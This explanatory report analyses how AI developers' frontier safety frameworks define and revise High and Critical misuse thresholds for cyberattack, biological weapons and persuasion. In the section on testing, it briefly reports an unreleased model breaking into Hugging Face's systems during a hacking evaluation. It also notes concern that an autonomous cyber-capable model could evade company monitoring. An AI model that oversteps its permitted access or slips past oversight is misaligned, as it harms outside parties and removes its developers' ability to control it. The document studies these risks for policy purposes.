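# High and Critical risk thresholds for AI misuse: how they are set and whether they are too high

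## What AI danger levels are and what they trigger

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models lists the abilities it considers dangerous and commits to protections once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers have written their own, and the companies borrow from one another. In its April 2025 revision, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI credited Meta's framework for some of its own criteria and noted that its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

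Under all of these documents, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y. The written description of X is a capability threshold. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in October 2024, for example, the company had to adopt stricter standards for security, release, or both when a model reached certain thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody acts to reduce it. When a model reaches a CCL, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before launch.

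The if-then form lets companies plan for a dangerous ability without predicting when it will arrive. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the original framework as a planning guide that the company wrote well before its models came near the levels in it. The drawback is that companies set the thresholds before they had seen the models. They have also revised them often. Anthropic was on the eighth version of its policy by May 2026, and that version changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Some legal duties now exist as well. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for those in California and the European Union, but it still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

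### High and Critical

OpenAI has two danger levels, High and Critical. It dropped two others, "low" and "medium", in 2025 because they played no part in its work. OpenAI classes a model as High when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", meaning that the model makes known routes to that harm easier or more common. A model is Critical when there is a meaningful risk that it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, one "with no ready precedent".

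OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A poisoning that killed two hundred people would not meet this definition, nor would a cyberattack that cost a country ten billion dollars. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it chose a high bar here so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

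Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also have suitable security controls during development, since a thief who copied the model would get the capability without the safeguards. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs protections against harmful actions by the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company.

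OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, because it could do damage from inside the laboratory through an intruder, a malicious employee or its own actions. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough at this level, and it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

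OpenAI can release a model rated High or Critical once it judges the model's safeguards sufficient. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity. The decision to release therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently minimize", a phrase to which it attached no number. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), complained that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

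Capitalized, "High" is the name of a level of capability, and the threshold for it could in principle be too low. A threshold is too high when a model has to become too capable before it triggers any action.

### One decision, step by step

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the process for a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause severe harm and how. At the High level in biology, the threat model is terrorism by people outside any government, using a known type of biological agent. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves this threat model.

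OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it meets five criteria. The model must have a plausible causal path to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe in the sense above. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it on the same scale and at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet these criteria in 2025, and OpenAI moved it out of the framework.

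The threshold comes from the threat model. In this case, it is roughly whether the model gives a novice enough help to make a known biological threat. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, and for each one it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for a "deep dive", which can involve specialists who probe the model by hand, independent evaluators, or studies in a real laboratory. Staff put the results of the automated tests into a Capabilities Report, and the group decides whether the model has reached the threshold. No score settles this alone, because OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

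If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a Safeguards Report. The report describes the ways the harm could occur in the planned release, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger protections or a more limited release.

The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available.

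The executives who decide whether to sell a model also choose the people who judge whether it is dangerous. This arrangement is fairly common in companies, but it makes the wording of the threshold more important. Words like "meaningful" and "reasonably" leave more to the judgment of the people applying the threshold than a precise definition would, which makes it easier to argue away just before a launch.

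### What the tests have to establish

Severe harm can come from misuse, when a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, or from a model acting on its own against the wishes of the people running it. The second kind of behavior occurred in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of its hacking ability. The two risks need different protections. Against malicious users, OpenAI trains models to refuse, watches for suspicious use, and restricts the strongest capabilities to customers it trusts. Screening customers does not help with a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory, where the useful protections are training the model to follow its instructions, monitoring it closely, and limiting what it can access. Most of the argument about High and Critical concerns misuse, but in cybersecurity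 the same thresholds have to cover both risks.

For misuse, the quantity to measure is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Any claim about uplift therefore needs a baseline, the tools or date that the comparison starts from. For biology, OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were in general use. If evaluators instead compared each new model with last year's models, each might add only a little, and many small steps could take the public from harmless tools to dangerous ones without any model crossing a threshold. A fixed date prevents that, but it goes further out of date each year. For the speeding up of AI research, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline instead.

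The cyber thresholds refer to zero-day exploits and hardened targets. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. A hardened target is a computer system that has been deliberately well defended. When OpenAI tested Astra, its experts chose a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model in plain terms as one that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into attacks without a human guiding each step.

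Testers can also miss some of what a model can do. Trying to bring out its full capabilities is called elicitation. OpenAI's evaluators use the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would look for equivalents. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better technique. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

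Because a test can miss a capability, a poor score is weak evidence of safety. Developers therefore sometimes use a "cannot rule out" standard, under which they treat a model as over the threshold when their tests fail to show that it is under. OpenAI applied this standard on 7 August 2026, when it announced that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It began to apply stricter controls immediately. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

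The "cannot rule out" standard becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. In practice, then, the standard lowers a threshold by an amount that depends on how good the tests are.

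### Two ways to get a threshold wrong

When a threshold is too high, a model can fall below it and still help someone cause severe harm, and the framework lets its developer release it without the safeguards that the danger calls for. The model may have other protections, but nobody has had to show that they would stop a capable and determined attacker. The threshold may be too high because of how it describes the capability, because its definition of severe harm leaves out disasters that most people would want to prevent, or because the baseline used for comparison hides how much help the model gives. Weak elicitation exposes the public just as much even when the wording is fine, because a model that is over the threshold appears to be under it.

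A threshold that is too low burdens useful work. Astra's safeguards give some idea of the size of that burden, though OpenAI imposed them because it believed the danger was real, so they are not evidence of a mistake. OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defending computer systems, and that they would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also estimated that monitoring models during training and testing added about 20 per cent to the computation being monitored. If a company applied such safeguards to a model that posed no serious threat, it would lose money, and hospitals and software firms would lose some of the help the model could have given them.

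People may also stop taking a low threshold seriously. If one model after another crosses it and nothing bad follows, staff start to treat the finding as paperwork, and managers look for a way to relax the rule. There is a small precedent in Anthropic's first policy, which called for evaluations every three months. The company once finished three days late, and then lengthened the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed and poorer tests. That may well have been the right decision, but it also shows how a company can relax a strict rule when following it seems to bring little benefit.

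A threshold that is too low is noticed quickly, because customers complain the same day a filter blocks their work. One that is too high does no visible harm until somebody exploits the gap, which may never happen. Commercial pressure would therefore probably push thresholds up, while fear of being blamed for a catastrophe would push them down. Adding levels could make this trade-off easier, because a lower level can trigger closer study without triggering the full set of safeguards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below some of its existing thresholds, which Flynn and colleagues say are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed its lower levels a year earlier.

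Critics raised the problem before any model had reached Critical. Stein-Perlman, for example, was "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber" in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. Whoever writes the next set of thresholds, at OpenAI or elsewhere, has to decide whether the present ones for cyberattack, biological weapons and persuasion are too high, that is, whether a model that falls short of High or Critical could already do the kind of damage that level is meant to prevent.

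## How the cyber, biological and persuasion levels are worded

In December 2023, OpenAI published four risk levels for each domain: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025 it kept only High and Critical and rewrote both, and it was still using the 2025 wording when it rated Astra in the late summer of 2026. The rewrite mostly lowered the cybersecurity levels, meaning that a less capable model now reaches them. It mostly raised the biology levels and removed the persuasion levels.

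Where a model could reach a level in more than one way, each way has its own row in the table below.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber, High | "high-value exploits against hardened targets", or a whole operation carried out from a detailed strategy | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Mostly down |
| Cyber, Critical: writing exploits | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | Zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Down |
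| Cyber, Critical: planning attacks | "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Same words | None |
| Biology, High: novices | Help for "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | Help for "novice" actors, compared with the tools of 2021 | Roughly none, but now with a fixed baseline |
| Biology, High: experts | "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector" | No equivalent | Up |
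| Biology, Critical: untrained people | Help that enables "anyone" to create a known threat | No equivalent (such a model is High) | Up |
| Biology, Critical: experts | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Same words | None |
| Biology, Critical: automation | Full production cycle of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | Full production cycle of a biological threat | Slightly up |
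| Persuasion, High | As effective as a "country-wide change agent" | No equivalent | Level removed |
| Persuasion, Critical | Can convince "almost anyone" to act against their interest | No equivalent | Level removed |

The rules attached to the levels changed too. In 2023 OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on every model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. On paper, then, Medium was the highest risk score a released model could have, although OpenAI later said that Low and Medium had played no part in its work. Since 2025 OpenAI has rated the model's capability without safeguards, and its Safety Advisory Group has judged separately whether the safeguards are good enough, so a judgment has replaced a test result. The old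 test had an obvious weakness, though, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on tests of dangerous tasks even if a determined user could get around the refusals.

### Cyberattack

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by writing working zero-day exploits on its own, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when a user gives it only a broad goal. In 2025, OpenAI changed "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems" in the exploit criterion and did not change the attack criterion.

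The old wording was close to impossible to satisfy. Taken literally, a model that could break every program in the world except one would have fallen short, and no evaluator could have shown that a model qualified, because nobody can test all software. "Many" is vague, but evaluators can at least gather evidence for it. The change may well have mattered for Astra. The expert assessments that OpenAI reported covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It takes some extrapolation to get from those, plus benchmark results, to "many" systems, and no amount of extrapolation would get to "all". (Astra might still have qualified through the attack-planning route, which was the same in both versions.)

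OpenAI's 2025 framework has a new threshold but still describes the danger as "exploits for all software", which is the 2023 standard. It also keeps the phrase "of all severity levels". Read literally, this phrase requires a model to write exploits for minor flaws as well as serious ones, although a model that could exploit only the serious ones would be nearly as dangerous.

In 2023, OpenAI justified the High cyber threshold by the scarcity of the best exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. A model that produced them would give many attackers something they could not otherwise get. Weaker capabilities did not count, because attackers could already buy the equivalent cheaply. The 2025 version instead reflects a concern that a large number of ordinary attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI gives two examples of removing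 bottlenecks to such attacks: automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model that can break into thousands of reasonably well-defended companies but not into an iPhone is High under the 2025 wording. Its rating under the 2023 wording is unclear. A model was also High in 2023 if it could follow a detailed strategy and carry out an operation "involving the above tasks", which could mean either the difficult exploits mentioned just before or the more routine steps listed under Medium. If it meant the difficult exploits, the model would have been Medium and OpenAI could have released it as it was. The 2025 level is higher in one small respect, because its examples involve actual exploitation, whereas in 2023 a proof of concept, which only demonstrates that an exploit works, was enough.

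In 2023 a model reached Medium if it made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks. That kind of help no longer has its own level, and the remaining thresholds mostly describe what a model can do alone. A model can reach Critical by writing exploits only if it works "without human intervention". If an expert has to step in once per exploit, the two together might be able to break into nearly anything without the model reaching Critical by this route. High is looser, since OpenAI's word "including" leaves room for other ways of removing bottlenecks, but both of its examples are about automation.

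### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's 2023 levels covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and they depended on how much training the user had and on how new and deadly the weapon was. A Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave experts better help with a known weapon. A model was High if it enabled people with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to make a weapon, or enabled an expert to develop a new one. It was Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon, enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole production process through connected equipment without human help.

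In both versions, OpenAI calls a new agent "highly dangerous" if it is comparable to those in Class A, the top rank in a list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). OpenAI explains that this means high mortality and ease of transmission, and says that such an agent could cause millions of deaths.

In 2023 OpenAI classed as Critical any model that would let an untrained person make a known weapon, because allowing anyone to make such weapons "would maximally extend accessibility". In 2025 it moved such models down to High. They must be at least High because someone with basic training can do anything with the model that an untrained person can. As a result of the change, OpenAI needs its protections against misuse only before it releases such a model, not while it develops one.

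It also dropped the criterion that rated a model High for helping experts develop a new but less deadly threat. That criterion had served as an early warning, because OpenAI called such a threat "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", for which vaccines and other defenses are much weaker or don't exist. Now this ability alone doesn't put a model at any level. The model may be High anyway, because one that can help experts with new agents will often be able to help a novice with known ones. But a model can have the first ability without the second, for instance if it is a specialized tool that only a trained biologist could use.

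Both removals probably follow from OpenAI's general definitions of 2025, under which High covers existing routes to severe harm and Critical covers new ones. A known weapon is an existing route, so it can't be Critical however many more people gain access to it. A weak new weapon seems to fit neither level, because it is a new route, which rules out High, and it isn't severe enough for Critical.

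The 2021 baseline, by contrast, makes the High threshold easier to reach. The 2023 text for High referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" without giving a date for comparison, so evaluators could have measured each new model against the last one. The comparison with 2021 is still demanding because OpenAI assumes that the novice has "unlimited access" to 2021 tools, so information that a patient person could have found with a 2021 search engine doesn't count as help from the model.

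Helping existing experts with known weapons counted as Medium risk in 2023 but no longer has a level. OpenAI had thought this risk was limited because experts already know a great deal and have reputations to lose.

### Persuasion

OpenAI approached persuasion in 2023 through its price. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. Each level therefore named the kind of human persuasion that a model could make cheap:

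- **Low:** content about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or as a conversation with a randomly assigned person.
- **High:** content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest".

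The step from Medium to High is very large. OpenAI could still release a Medium model, even though it thought such a model would significantly help scammers and biased journalists and could affect politics much as hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" would. A model more persuasive than nearly every professional campaigner, but less persuasive than a national leader, would presumably also have been Medium. OpenAI gave no example of a country-wide change agent. It wanted the comparison to be empirical, but there is no obvious experiment for comparing a chatbot's persuasiveness with that of a leader such as Gandhi.

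Critical was easier to picture than High. It described a model that could persuade "almost anyone" to act against their own interests, whereas con artists persuade only some people. OpenAI called such a model a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. High, the level between Medium and Critical, was the lowest at which the rules would have blocked a release, but it was the least clearly defined of the four.

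OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, so no model can now be rated High or Critical for it, however persuasive the model is. OpenAI addresses persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse.

### How OpenAI chose the levels

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the empirical study of catastrophic risk from AI was "nascent" and that its levels from Medium upward were "therefore speculative". It gave a short rationale for each level. It mostly set the thresholds where a model would supply something attackers lack, such as rare exploits or the expertise of trained scientists or skilled persuaders. That is a sensible way to rank dangers, but it doesn't estimate how much more harm would follow when a model crossed a threshold.

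The 2025 version starts from threat models. In biology, the threat for High is more frequent terrorism with known agents, and the threat for Critical is the spread of the ability to create a new agent that could kill millions. In cybersecurity, the threat for High is a larger volume of existing attacks. OpenAI is also concerned that a model with High cyber capability that can act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, and that OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk as well. The threat for Critical in cybersecurity is one person or group causing a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

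Of these four, only the new biological agent comes with an estimate of the harm. The others describe more attacks, or worse ones, without quantifying the increase. OpenAI made its general definition of the harm more exact in 2025, changing "many individuals" to thousands of people while keeping the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. But the framework contains no calculation linking that definition to the thresholds. OpenAI judged that a model that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets is capable enough to contribute to harm on that scale, and other experts might have chosen a different threshold.

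The five criteria of 2025 (plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable) determine which domains have thresholds, but not where those thresholds are set. Almost any crime becomes "net new" at a low enough cost, so that criterion excludes little by itself. "Instantaneous or irremediable" excludes more, because it leaves out slow harms that a society has time to correct.

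A domain can meet the severity criterion as clearly as any other and still have no threshold, partly because its danger is hard to measure. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics that have no High or Critical level. It explained that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that materials such as fissile fuel are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the development of these weapons outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to think that a chatbot adds little, and to avoid testing the question in a company laboratory.

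### OpenAI's wording in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a second set of levels for regulators, with three tiers for cyberattack and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. Tier 1 sits below them, roughly where Low and Medium used to be. In cybersecurity, for example, a Tier 1 model may give material technical help to an active operation that uses known methods, and in biology it may give experts a little extra help.

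The tiers are sometimes more specific than the Preparedness Framework. A Tier 2 cyber model gives substantial help to "small organizations", while the definition of High doesn't specify who the attackers are. In biology, OpenAI's example of "meaningful" help to a novice is accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet, similar to what they would get by talking directly to an expert. This is probably the clearest public account of where OpenAI thinks High in biology begins.

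The compliance framework also shows how loosely the capability wording is tied to the amount of harm. It defines severe risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. That threshold is far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, yet the compliance framework describes its two upper tiers in almost the same words as High and Critical. This similarity would be surprising if OpenAI had fitted the wording closely to a disaster that kills thousands.

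This document covers persuasion again, now under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. The category has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better here than testing models beforehand.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version and covers training as well as release, but it did not give a new definition of High or Critical. Two weeks later, when it confirmed Astra's rating, it quoted both routes to Critical in essentially their April 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, covers research, use inside the company and public release in turn. Without a replacement, the 2025 wording is the best available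 guide to what High and Critical mean.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Companies use the word "critical" differently. Google DeepMind reviews a model's safety before launch if the model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so a CCL is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one.

Google DeepMind also added a persuasion threshold, five months after OpenAI had dropped its own. Flynn and colleagues announced the CCL for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts the company has identified. The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, and must be reasonably expected to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, so a small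 chance of an enormous harm can count. This wording is easier to test than OpenAI's "country-wide change agent" because an experimenter can measure how far people's beliefs move during a series of conversations. It is much harder to measure whether changed beliefs lead to severe harm, and Google DeepMind leaves that to judgment.

In the same update, Google DeepMind "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Narrowing a definition like this tends to raise the threshold, since some capabilities that used to qualify no longer do. The company said it still applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a CCL. Its newer Tracked Capability Levels, which exist only in certain domains, may cover some of what the narrower definitions leave out.

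Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold is close to OpenAI's High, but a model could reach one without reaching the other. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and it is easier for a model to help a graduate than someone who has taken a single biology course. "Significantly help" is also a weaker condition than OpenAI's "enables". But Anthropic's wording covers using the weapon as well as making it, so a model that helped only in the laboratory might not reach the threshold.

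Anthropic's upper threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. The policy describes the attackers as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programs. The model would let them do everything from designing an agent to deploying it, when they would otherwise have had to recruit one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so Anthropic's baseline is two years later than OpenAI's, and the threshold doesn't count any help that the chatbots of 2023 could already give.

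OpenAI's Critical level for biology is similar in scale, but it applies when a model enables an expert to develop the new agent, while Anthropic's upper threshold applies when a team can develop it without the expert. A model that made a leading virologist far more dangerous, but could not replace one, might be Critical at OpenAI and below the upper threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic has also changed its thresholds more than once. In March 2025 it added one for models that would substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May of that year it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

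Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattack or persuasion, so under this policy no level of hacking ability alone obliges Anthropic to do anything. The other two rows in its table of thresholds cover AI systems that might sabotage the work they are trusted with, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic says its usage policy and other research address risks outside the framework. It also reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so a cyberattack that cost a few hundred billion dollars could be severe by OpenAI's definition without being catastrophic by Anthropic's.

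Anthropic has also changed what it does when a model crosses one of its thresholds. Since February 2026, its policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. For known weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers and controls on who can bypass them. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Under a comparable exception in OpenAI's 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without similar ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. In both cases, the protections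 that a threshold triggers can become weaker without any change to the threshold itself.

Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its top level for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. A model that gave an attacker a great deal of help would fall short of this level if the attacker could have managed with other tools. The result can also depend on what other companies have already released. If an evaluator counted rival models as existing tools, and two companies released equally dangerous models a month apart, the later one would not meet the test. OpenAI's 2021 baseline, by contrast, means that an evaluator ignores rival chatbots when deciding whether a model is High in biology.

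## The case for a high bar

People who defend high thresholds mostly accept that AI can also cause smaller harms, but they argue that a company should save its slowest and most expensive procedures for the few dangers that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI says that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm, and its "high bar" is meant to keep attention on those. A company has a limited number of specialists who can spend weeks testing a model, and it will delay only so many launches. If every model that could help with card fraud went through the same process, the specialists would spend most of their time on card fraud, because it is much more common.

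Flynn and colleagues gave a similar reason for narrowing Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, writing that the company addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". The current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same principle to protections, "thus balancing safety with innovation". For example, the company recommends different levels of security for a model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy without safeguards. For a model that reaches the cyber level, it recommends fairly strong security. It concedes that a well-resourced state might want to steal such a model, but it expects automated defense and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security despite that harm.

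Proportion is a value judgment that people can apply differently. Thirty cyberattacks that cost ten billion dollars each would do as much damage as one attack that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but none would meet it alone. Someone could accept all of OpenAI's factual claims and still want more focus on the smaller attacks. Most of the other arguments for a high bar rest on empirical claims.

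### Only added risk should count

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and rival models already create. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this idea central to the debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. They proposed that anyone who claims a misuse risk should work through six steps:

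1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven published studies, on dangers ranging from bioweapons to voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six. One study, for example, had found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that information was already available on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues said that the studies on their own had not shown an increase in risk, but they did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary.

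They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could run the same tools first, and no criminal was known to have used an open model for this purpose. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, so their method doesn't always lead to a low estimate.

If a threshold is triggered by a capability that adds nothing to what attackers already have, its safeguards cost money and prevent no harm. This is a good reason to measure uplift and not just knowledge. But how high the threshold should be still depends on the baseline for measuring uplift. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, so neither comparison includes rival models.

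Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion about cyber risk also came with stated assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. The evidence has changed since then. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles used to measure skill. Even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, both novices and technically trained people found the harder puzzles very difficult. By 2026, people with no security expertise could solve all of them with AI agents. But RAND also points out that such tests measure only offense, not the help that defenders get from the same models. The ability to attack has clearly spread, but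 these results can't show whether attackers have gained more than defenders.

Many doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but few commit murder. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the long training that gives people dangerous skills also gives them a moral code, whereas AI gives the ability to people without that training. It may also be that people who want to kill rarely complete ten years of medical training. If Schneier is right, the fact that experts already have some knowledge is weak evidence about the marginal risk of giving it to everyone else.

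A more recent version of the marginal-risk argument compares closed models with open ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing computer systems. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model, came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and an independent evaluation found it competitive with both on structured security tasks.

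The same evaluation found that Kimi was worse than the closed models at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, which is much of what OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe. Restricting the closed models could therefore give defenders time, perhaps months, to fix flaws before an open model catches up. Uren's argument is stronger for ordinary hacking, which no longer requires a frontier model, than for the rare capabilities that a high threshold is supposed to catch.

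### Defenders need the same skills

A model that can find software flaws can help attackers, but it can also help maintainers make their software safer. While OpenAI was testing Astra's ability to write exploits, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) makes the general argument that attack and defense often rely on the same knowledge, and that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". The company said its security agent, Aardvark, had already found new vulnerabilities in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that by April 2026 OpenAI planned to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt.

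A company that let its model find flaws but not exploit them would hurt defenders. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains why in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI refusals. It is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, because an apparent vulnerability may be unreachable or matter only in an unusual configuration. Researchers also need a controlled attack to check that a repair works.

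The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A software company can send its users a fix, but a new disease may require a vaccine that doesn't exist. Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction. It cites automated defense as a reason for lighter security around cyber models, and the difficulty of building defenses as a reason to worry about the theft of models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

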